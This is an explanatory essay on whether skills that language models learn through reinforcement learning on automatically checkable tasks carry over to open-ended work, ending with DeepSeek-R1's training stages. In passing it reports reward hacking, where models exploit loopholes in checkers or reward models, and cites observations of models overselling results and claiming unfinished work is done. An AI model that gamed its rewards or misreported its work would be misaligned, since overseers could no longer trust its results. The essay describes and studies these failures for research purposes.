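# Verifiable rewards, LLM judges and human ratings: do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

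## The question and the three sources of reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, usually show it examples of good answers, and then use RL to make its answers more correct or useful. The score can come from a program that checks the answer, from another language model that grades it, or from people who say what they prefer.

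Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from training in which a program scores their answers, which is easy to do in those fields. Much other work can't be scored this way. No program can establish whether a short story is good, whether a research plan is worth a year of someone's time or whether a company should enter a new market. Researchers disagree about how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to such work, and the answer matters for predicting what AI systems will be able to do outside mathematics and code.

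### How a score changes a model

Suppose a model is asked to add up the prime numbers below 30, for which the correct answer is 129. It gets the question eight times and, because it picks each word partly at random, writes eight different solutions. Three end in 129 and five in some other number. A few lines of code compare each final number with 129 and score the correct attempts 1 and the wrong ones 0, for an average of 0.375. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for a correct attempt and −0.375 for a wrong one. It then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the word choices in the correct attempts become more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, refines this scheme. A full training run repeats the cycle over thousands of tasks.

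The score in this example depends only on the final number, so a solution that reached 129 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same +0.625 as one with correct reasoning.

The cycle also needs some successes. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the differences are zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. The effect may be visible in a mathematics run that Noukhovitch (2026) analysed question by question in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*. He sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, by how the model did before RL. The "hard" group held every problem the model had missed in all 32 attempts, and he split the rest evenly into a medium group (3.8% correct on average) and an easy one (22.7%). The overall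 score rose during training, but most of the rise came from the easy group, and the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard problems. The model did not practise on these test problems, so the argument about zero differences applies to them only indirectly, but the pattern is what one would expect if training problems of similar difficulty had given the algorithm little to learn from.

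In general form, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a task, y is the model's attempt at it, r(x, y) is the score of that attempt, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model being trained differs from π₀. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities separate. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. *Training Overview*, a textbook chapter on RL from human preferences, describes the same two parts, a proxy reward and a distance-based regulariser.

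For a score of 0 or 1, the best trade-off is reached when training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). In the example, the odds start at 3 to 5, a success rate of 37.5%. With β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, which raises the success rate to about 82%. With β = 0.1, the rate passes 99.9%.

Developers may accept the lower score because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. A model that learns too much from one reward can get worse at everything else, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimization. The penalty helps guard against this. Another danger is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Changing the source of the reward changes only r in the formula, but different rewards can go wrong in different ways.

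### Programs, judges and people

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its main attraction is scale. If a person has to check each attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, as the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Harder tasks also need scarcer and more expensive graders. With an automatic check, computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can continue.

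Programs also make scoring mistakes, particularly on tasks less clear-cut than arithmetic. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes training agents to operate desktop software, using Python scripts that inspect the result and return a score. Expert reviewers checked 160 of the agents' attempts and agreed with the script on 82.5% of them, so by their standard about one score in six was wrong. Agreement was 78% on general desktop applications, which implies about 90% on the scientific software that made up the rest.

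Some of these errors are loopholes that a model can learn to exploit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of building a language model, describes computer-terminal tasks in which scripts check files, computed values or running time. Before training, the developers gave an agent a full catalogue of known reward hacks and told it to try them on the checkers. They removed every task on which the agent could cheat, as well as tasks that a strong model could not solve in a set number of attempts. Preparing verifiable rewards of this kind takes considerable human and machine labour, even if producing each score afterwards takes almost none.

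An LLM judge is a language model that is prompted or specially trained to grade another model's output. Toner says its great advantage is flexibility, since a developer can ask it to evaluate almost anything. But nobody can guarantee that its grades will reflect correctness or agree with expert opinion, so each use is an experiment. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a single yes-or-no verdict on a complex answer can be noisy, because the answer may meet some requirements and miss others. A checklist lets the judge give partial credit, as does a rubric, which assigns weights to the criteria.

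Models can judge much faster than human experts, as an older experiment shows. *FormalAlign* (2024) examined whether mathematical statements kept their meaning when a model translated them into the language of Lean, a proof checker. Lean can check a proof but cannot check whether a translation is faithful. Four human experts needed about three hours each for 80 items, or a little over two minutes per item. A model trained for the task took less than two minutes for the whole set and was right 65% of the time, while a general GPT-4 model acting as judge was right 47.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Models have improved enormously since then, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the difference in speed remains.

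Human preference ratings come from people who pick the better of two answers or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People can't rate attempts as fast as a training run produces them, so developers collect ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to score the attempts. RL on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A preference carries less information than a correct answer. Lambert observes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, contrasts learning from human ratings with RLVR and describes the two as complementary. With human ratings, the main difficulty is estimating what people value from judgements that are noisy and differ from person to person.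 When a program checks the answer, the reward is nearly exact, and the main difficulty is finding rare successes among a vast number of possible answers, as in the group of eight failures above.

Price estimates vary widely. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of reading notes on Lambert's book, gives $1 to $10 for one human preference and less than a cent for an item that a model produces. A blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, puts a human comparison at $0.30 to $0.67. The saving from using a model is 100-fold to 1,000-fold in the notes and elevenfold in the blog post. These are rough estimates from personal websites, and they show little more than that models are cheaper. Human ratings are still used despite their higher price. Lambert reports that model-made preferences perform comparably in academic work, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive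 advantage.

| | Program | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per score | Computing time, after the work of building the checker | Perhaps a cent or less | Roughly $0.30 to $10 per comparison; far less once a reward model does the scoring |
| Speed | Often seconds; longer if large programs have to run | Seconds | Minutes or more; seconds through a reward model |
| What it can cover | Known answers, software tests, formal proofs, explicit constraints | Almost anything that fits in a prompt | Anything a rater can assess in the time available |
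| Noise | Usually the same verdict every time, though it may be the wrong one | Higher for one overall verdict on a complex answer | Raters disagree with one another |
| Typical failure | An attempt passes through a loophole in the check | The grade follows features that do not make the work better | Raters favour an answer that pleases over one that is right |

### What makes a task hard to check

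The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. In such a task, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked in a few seconds, and many can be checked at the same time. The result of the check also tracks the quality of the solution closely, and it ranks solutions by degree instead of sorting them into right and wrong. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of unit size, a geometry problem of the sort that Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles. A program can measure any arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

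Wei also states a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He cites as evidence the benchmarks of the past decade, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would have been unlikely to become popular. Few hard-to-check tasks became established benchmarks, so there were few cases that could have contradicted the law.

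*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a set of criteria for people who write tasks, gives a more practical test. Two experts who read the task description should each be able to write a checker, and any solution that passes one checker should also pass the other. A request to make a game more fun fails this test, and the criteria rule it out.

Being easy to check is different from having a definite answer, as two of Toner's examples show. Whether a certain chain of reactions will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but someone must run a laboratory experiment to learn it. A poem under fixed constraints has no single correct version, yet checking the constraints is easy. The poem is therefore better material for large-scale RL, and the Allen Institute for AI has trained a model on requests of this type, such as keeping an answer to a given length or leaving out certain words. In such training,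 a program checks only the constraints, so a dull poem that meets them gets full marks. Kyars can therefore call writing "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?* without contradicting Toner.

All of this depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how hard it is to produce a piece of work and how hard it is to tell whether it is good. For example, Toner, who calls herself a terrible designer, can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Where the gap is wide, a model may be able to grade work it could not have produced, which is the hope behind LLM judges. The gap is also useful after training, because a model can attempt a problem many times and submit an attempt that passes the check.

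The gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking the answer varies in size and even in direction. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei's extreme case is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years of study to confirm. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it line by line. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, makes a similar point about proofs, which a proof assistant such as Lean can verify even when they are hard to find.

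This kind of preparation works only where there is something to prepare, and tasks can be hard to check in two different ways. Some are slow or expensive to check but have a result that can eventually be observed. A laboratory can run the reaction, a forecast can be compared with what happened, and a manager can reread a strategy memo six months later in light of events. These results arrive too slowly for a training loop that needs eight scores on each of thousands of tasks, but a developer with enough money and time can collect a modest number of them.

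On other tasks, experts continue to disagree over time. For example, whether a research programme is promising may be as contested after two years as it was at the start. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes tasks that are especially difficult because they lack clear criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One of its examples is dividing resources among research directions, which requires taste, the ability to choose well before the outcome is known and when no rule settles the choice. Adding raters helps with random errors but does not remove a systematic bias that they share, and RL will train the model to satisfy that bias.

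A task can also be hard to evaluate simply because its goal is unclear, according to *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems. A better specification might fix that, but writing one is often a large part of the job.

A task can also look uncheckable because nobody has yet made a decent attempt at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two programs argue over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels at a time. Each model had three tries, and each try was scored on how many of 14 requirements it met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The essay argues that a checker that saw only the earliest attempts would have found almost no differences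 between them, so the task would have seemed unfit for RL. This is a good reason to be cautious about calling tasks uncheckable today. However, the evidence comes from a single task that was mostly code, and its requirements could be derived from a published paper, which isn't possible for a contested question of taste.

### Toner's two questions and two kinds of transfer

In 2025 Toner argued that the pace of AI progress over the next couple of years would depend heavily on where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far gains in auto-graded areas would carry over to everything else. She guessed that developers would find ways to grade some further areas, covering a small share of what people want from AI. She also guessed that training there would generalise well enough for small hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or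 thousands of examples per area, to cover the rest. She was unsure how broad each area would be. One dataset might be enough to produce a personal assistant, or developers might need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

Developers have made progress on the first question. *SCALECUA* alone generated 22,322 automatically scored tasks across ten categories of desktop application and 5,529 in scientific software, though the expert audit suggests that such expansion can introduce considerable error. The second question is important but harder to answer. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. For all other tasks, improvement has to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from generalisation, which he can only hope will occur.

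Such generalisation is called transfer, meaning an improvement on tasks of a kind that the training did not include. The new tasks may differ in subject, in whether a program can score them, or in both. If a model trains on mathematics and then does better on chemistry questions that come with an answer key, only the subject is new, because a program can score the chemistry too. A model may also train on code that has to pass tests and then write code that other programmers find easier to read and maintain, which is an improvement in the same subject that no program can score. Going from mathematics to short stories involves both changes, so if training on mathematics doesn't improve a model's stories, that result alone doesn't show which change prevented the transfer.

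The evidence for these two kinds of transfer also differs in quality. Researchers can measure transfer to a new subject with the same cheap programs they use for training. They need LLM judges or human raters to measure transfer to work that no program can score, so the noise and bias in the table above affect the results. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing tests therefore contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and may overstate what models can do on long projects.

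Observations from everyday use suggest the same thing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a sharp rise in expectations for large software tasks, specifically those that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their results, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not. These faults appear mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, fall outside routine software work, or are hard to check by program. This pattern is consistent with weak transfer to uncheckable work, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that models do worse on harder tasks. Difficulty, subject and means of checking all change together, so only an experiment that varies them one at a time could distinguish between the explanations.

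## Why skills might or might not carry over

RL on checkable tasks clearly makes models better at those tasks, but researchers disagree about what else it changes. If a model mostly learns ways of working, such as checking a result before relying on it, almost any task could benefit, but if it mostly learns methods for particular kinds of problem, the gains will stay close to the training tasks. Some researchers think weak performance on uncheckable work comes instead from what the model learned before RL or from the conditions it works under.

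### General habits

One argument for transfer is that checkable tasks teach models general habits of problem solving. In a review of 2025 that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy observed that training on mathematics and code puzzles leads models to split a problem into steps and to go back when a step fails. Someone writing a business plan also has to divide up the work, notice mistakes and drop an approach that is failing. A model that learned these habits from equations should therefore apply them to business plans and write better ones.

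Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, examined how much such habits matter during RL. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's solutions included a lot of checking and backtracking, while Llama's included very little.

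To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Llama imitate worked solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, and then began RL. Llama caught up with Qwen, and it did equally well when the solutions displayed the habits but all ended in wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. So the habits made the later training effective, and neither correct examples nor longer answers can explain the result.

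The same experiment gives reasons to doubt that the habits are general. RL can strengthen a habit only if it already appears in some successful attempts, so the outcome depends on earlier training. RL also favors habits that earn reward on the training task. After Llama was trained on examples of four habits together, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Countdown puzzles are short, so subgoals may add little there, but a model would need them for a long project.

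Qwen also changed how it checked its answers. At first it explained why an attempt failed, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it listed candidate solutions without comment until one fitted. This works in Countdown because it is obvious when a total equals the target, in this case 32. A novelist who tries out ten endings gets no comparable signal. The experiment is good evidence that RL builds on habits a model already has, but it did not measure whether those habits improve work that no program can score.

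### Breadth of training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects transfer for a different reason. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he compared RL to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on pages from across the internet and generalised better. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it do a rough linear regression, a task it had never been trained on in that form. He thinks RL is now going through the same change, as developers move from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

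Amodei puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says models might master everything verifiable and generalise many of those skills, but still be unable to do some of the remaining work. He considers this unlikely because he says models already generalise substantially from verifiable to unverifiable tasks. He gave no figures for this in his answer, and he runs a company that would benefit if it were true.

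The comparison with GPT-2 is weakened by a difference in the training data. Pretraining on more of the internet added novels, essays and arguments, so the model practised on the kinds of text it would later have to write. Adding more RL tasks covers more subjects, but if every task needs an automatic score, the training still includes no work that can't be scored automatically. Amodei counts subjective rewards, such as those in RLHF, as part of RL, but if training includes them, an improvement in novel-writing might come from the raters' feedback rather than from transfer from mathematics.

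Patel doubts that models generalise as well as Amodei says. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points to the companies that build RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that developers would not need to build in each skill if models were close to learning as people do. Amodei replies in the interview that developers collect these tasks to get models to generalise, just as no one chooses a pretraining document to teach that document. Either account could explain why developers buy so many environments. A more informative test would be whether a model gets better at a kind of work for which nobody has built an environment.

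Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed a similar test in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might carry over to areas where data is harder to collect, such as travel booking. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer was something to watch for.

Others take positions in between. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which still allows for some transfer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on that interview, largely sides with Amodei but expects skills to work less well away from the training tasks. It adds that many jobs have more verifiable parts than they seem to. For example, a program can check the fuel calculations for a Mars mission. Checking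 parts helps less when quality depends on how they fit together, as in a novel, which can have a consistent timeline and still have a dull plot.

### Progress that people do not notice

Models may also be improving at hard-to-check work without anyone noticing. People tend to judge a research idea or an experimental design by whether they could use it. If each new model's work is better but still not usable, people will see only failures and conclude that nothing has changed. Once a model produces work they can use, the improvement will seem sudden.

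When a task has many requirements, becoming more reliable on each one can sharply raise a model's chance of meeting them all. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, as in the trial where 12 OpenAI models tried to reproduce an experiment from 2018. If a model meets each requirement independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴. That is 4% at p = 0.8, 23% at p = 0.9 and 87% at p = 0.99. Real requirements are not independent, but the trial included failures of this sort. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made two opposing debaters cooperate.

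This is a reason not to treat today's unusable research ideas as proof that models have stopped improving, but it is not evidence that they are improving. Each new model differs from the last in its pretraining as well as its RL, so even a steady rise in quality would not show that practice on checkable tasks caused it. Testing the argument also requires a measure with finer steps than usable and unusable, because otherwise any lack of visible progress could be explained as hidden progress.

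### Verifier's law

Wei's verifier's law is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI on. He thinks this is because a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. He also thinks slow feedback is why progress in the physical world has lagged behind the digital world. He therefore predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much more capable on verifiable tasks than on others.

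However, the law is about training a model directly on a task. It implies that developers will find it hard to train a model on novels, but a model might still learn something about novels from other training. Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, does not test whether skills carry over. It searches for a solution to one problem at a time, such as the best arrangement of 11 hexagons, and can succeed without learning anything useful for another problem. The law leads to a jagged edge only if little carries over. Karpathy's account fits this assumption. He says that models advance quickly on anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, and lag on creative and strategic tasks and on those that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

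*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* (2026), an essay co-written with the model Claude Opus 4.7, argues that missing verifiers are not the main obstacle. People acquire literary taste and scientific judgement from noisy, incomplete feedback. According to the essay, a learner develops its own sense of what is good, and outside rewards only have to keep it roughly on course.

The essay argues that learners develop judgement about the things they control. A child who chooses her own science project, carries it out and sees the result learns something about which questions are worth asking, while one who is given a finished plan learns only to carry out plans. Pretraining, the longest phase of a model's training, gives the model no choices. The essay suggests that much of the network's internal structure has settled by the time RL begins, so RL can sharpen existing abilities but cannot easily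 add a new point of view.

The essay cites a classic experiment on two kittens as support. One walked around a chamber while the other rode through the same scenes in a basket, and only the one that walked developed normal coordination. The experiment is only an analogy for how language models learn. To test the idea directly, researchers could let one copy of a model choose its research projects, assign the same projects to another copy, and give both the same feedback.

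### Checks during training and during work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that a cheap check helps a model twice. Developers can use it as a reward during training, and the model can use it again while doing the job. He sorts tasks into three tiers:

1. Software tasks that the model itself can check easily and cheaply, such as rebuilding a program whose correct behaviour is known.
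2. Tasks that developers can readily score for training or evaluation but the model can't easily check, such as a question whose answer key only the developers have.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check, such as choosing a direction for research.

Greenblatt thinks performance falls much more between tiers 1 and 2 than between tiers 2 and 3. In tier 1, the model can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat until its budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. In tier 2, the model may have had just as much RL, but it has no such tests to reveal its mistakes, so they stay in the finished work.

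Being able to recognise a success can make a large difference even when the underlying skill is the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task. Given ten attempts, it will deliver a correct result about 89% of the time if it can tell which attempts succeeded, and 20% of the time if it can't.

Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's own tasks. By early 2026 he put the ratio at about 20. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so automatic scoring can't by itself explain the difference. He attributes most of the difference to how easily a model can check its work and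 improve it in small steps, and to many of METR's unsolved tasks not being typical software work. His estimate of the ratio rests partly on his own software trials, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it describes.

If Greenblatt is right, a model that writes excellent code but mediocre strategy memos may do so because it can run tests on the code but not on the memos, rather than because its skills failed to carry over. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to remove the tests from the coding task or allow only one attempt at each task.

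He explains poor taste separately. In his experience, taste improves considerably more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. This may be because taste comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the relevant domain, and does not currently carry over well between domains. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, which would explain the slower improvement.

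Software doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Developers have applied a great deal of RL to code, yet Greenblatt finds that poor taste is often the main bottleneck on less precisely specified software tasks, and that it lowers code quality even on very precisely specified ones. The rewards may have measured whether programs worked but not whether they were well designed. If so, taste would depend on what the reward measures, and more RL in the same domain would not be enough to produce it.

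*AI in 2025*, a long review essay, describes a more general version of the idea that pretraining sets the limit. On this view, RLVR makes a model more likely to produce on the first attempt an answer it could already produce occasionally, but doesn't give it new abilities. The essay adds that this would matter little even if true. A company that gets a sound answer every time instead of one time in twenty has gained a great deal, whether or not the model already had the ability.

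### How much might carry over

The same essay concluded in December 2025 that transfer from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one remained unclear after two years of trying. A commenter objected that anyone could see the transfer by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to explain a scientific paper and propose follow-up experiments, because a model with only pretraining would do far worse. This comparison can't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because Claude had also learned from human examples and ratings. The commenter accepted that a model could do as well without those rewards if people wrote enough example answers, but thought this would be prohibitively expensive.

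The essay's author guessed that the spillover is below 10%, meaning that a proportional gain on checkable tasks would bring less than a tenth of that gain on other tasks. A commenter guessed that matching the effect of direct training would most likely take three to ten times as many examples from a nearby checkable task. The commenter had in mind using olympiad problems to improve a model's judgement of which of two proofs is clearer.

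Neither guess is based on a measurement. Even the higher multiple could be affordable, because scoring a mathematics answer with a program costs much less than paying an expert to compare two proofs. But the commenter was considering tasks that are similar to each other, and the cost could be far higher for short stories or business strategy.

One researcher looked for measurable causes of models' uneven ability across METR's task suite. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, including whether a model could easily check a reasonable stand-in for the task's score, whether the task needed new ideas and whether it resembled common training tasks. The researcher then compared these ratings with how far four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better or worse than their time horizons predicted.

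The results gave little support to any simple explanation. The three features that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects, and one effect was in the wrong direction. One of the three was close to Greenblatt's category, tasks that take few resources to check and need no new ideas. In the wider set of features, only whether known approaches could solve the task was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

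This counts somewhat against the idea that ease of checking alone explains where models do well. It provides little evidence about transfer to uncheckable work, because every task in the suite has an automatic score and most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The researcher still believes that models' ability is uneven, and suspects that it depends on how close a task is to the training data and whether a model can improve its solution bit by bit.

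### Results that would separate the arguments

Several of these arguments can be true at once. For example, RL might make useful habits more common across many tasks while taste still depends on pretraining. But the arguments predict different results when an experiment changes only one part of the training or the task.

| Argument | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
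| General habits | After RL on mathematics alone, a model checks and revises other kinds of work more often, and that work improves | The habits appear only where there is a definite answer, or they appear and the work gets no better |
| Breadth of training | Performance on a kind of work that training omits rises as developers add other kinds | Performance stays flat until developers add that kind of work |
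| Hidden progress | Detailed scores on hard-to-check work rise from model to model while few outputs are usable | Detailed scores stay flat as well |
| Verifier's law, with little transfer | More RL on checkable tasks widens the gap between these and hard-to-check tasks | Both kinds of task improve at a similar rate |
| Control over exploration | A model gains more taste from choosing its own projects than from working on assigned ones with the same feedback | The choice of projects makes no difference |
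| Checks during work | A coding model loses much of its advantage when it has no tests to run | The advantage remains without tests |
| Taste from pretraining or same-domain RL | Two models with the same pretraining show equal taste in writing, even if one has had much more RL on mathematics | The model with more RL on mathematics shows better taste in writing |

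## DeepSeek-R1: training on answers a program can check

The effects of verifiable rewards are easiest to examine in DeepSeek-R1, because its developers published the rewards, the algorithm and test results from each stage of training. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised account that September.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero learned from RL alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1 had further training to make its answers readable and helpful.

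### From scores to advantages

R1-Zero's reward had two parts of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a marked place, and a program compared it with the known answer. In programming, a compiler and a set of tests checked the model's code. The format reward required the model to write its reasoning between a pair of tags, but the content of that reasoning did not affect the score.

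DeepSeek's reasoning tasks also included logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. The developers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to verify. They also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same question. DeepSeek's model wrote 16 attempts per question. Each attempt i then received an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

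Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If three of eight attempts are correct, as in the earlier example of adding up primes, and all eight have the right format, their scores differ only in accuracy. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

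Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β · KL

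Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. Raising ρᵢ for a correct attempt increases the total, as does lowering it for a wrong one. The "clip" limits how much a single round of attempts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, a correct attempt from the group above contributes 1.29 at first and 1.55 once it has become 20% more likely, and any further increase in its probability adds nothing.

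DeepSeek used a much looser limit in R1's first RL stage, setting ε to 10, so a correct attempt could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. Guo and colleagues found that a low limit removed much of the learning signal, while a high one could make training unstable.

The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. DeepSeek made this penalty small (β = 0.001) and replaced the frozen copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over a long run the model could move far from where it started.

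An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. This second model is usually about as large as the model that writes the attempts. Predicting the reward is difficult because the writing model may correct early mistakes later in a long solution. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

### What improved and what did not

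Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model made from the same base model, scored 39.2% on the same test. R1-Zero also did better than V3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems (50.0% against 36.2%), and ranked above 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

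Accuracy also rose on difficult problems, from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of five levels in a standard mathematics test. The model already solved many of these problems before RL, so training on similar ones would have produced many correct answers to reinforce.

R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer during training. Words for checking and reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common, although the model was not rewarded for the words themselves. This agrees with the Countdown experiment, in which RL strengthened habits that helped a model reach the target.

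The base model mattered too. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on two smaller base models, their AIME results did not improve meaningfully.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. A solution with the right answer earned full marks even if it used both languages, so training did not discourage mixing them.

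R1-Zero also did poorly on some tasks that a program can score. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as format requirements, it scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model and 86.1% for V3. On Aider-Polyglot, which requires edits to existing code in a set format, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for V3. The training had rewarded other things, and its benefits did not carry over even to these related, checkable tasks.

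The developers later addressed one of the defects, language mixing, by adding a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results. The reward was workable because words are easy to count, but the developers had no comparable formula for good writing.

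### Adding rewards for helpfulness and safety

R1's training had four stages. In the first, the developers took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model to imitate several thousand of them. In the second, they ran RL on reasoning tasks, with the language reward included.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual answers, and trained the base model on the combined set. The last stage was another round of RL, which used both program-checked rewards and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

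| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on reasoning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of several thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning, with a language reward | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
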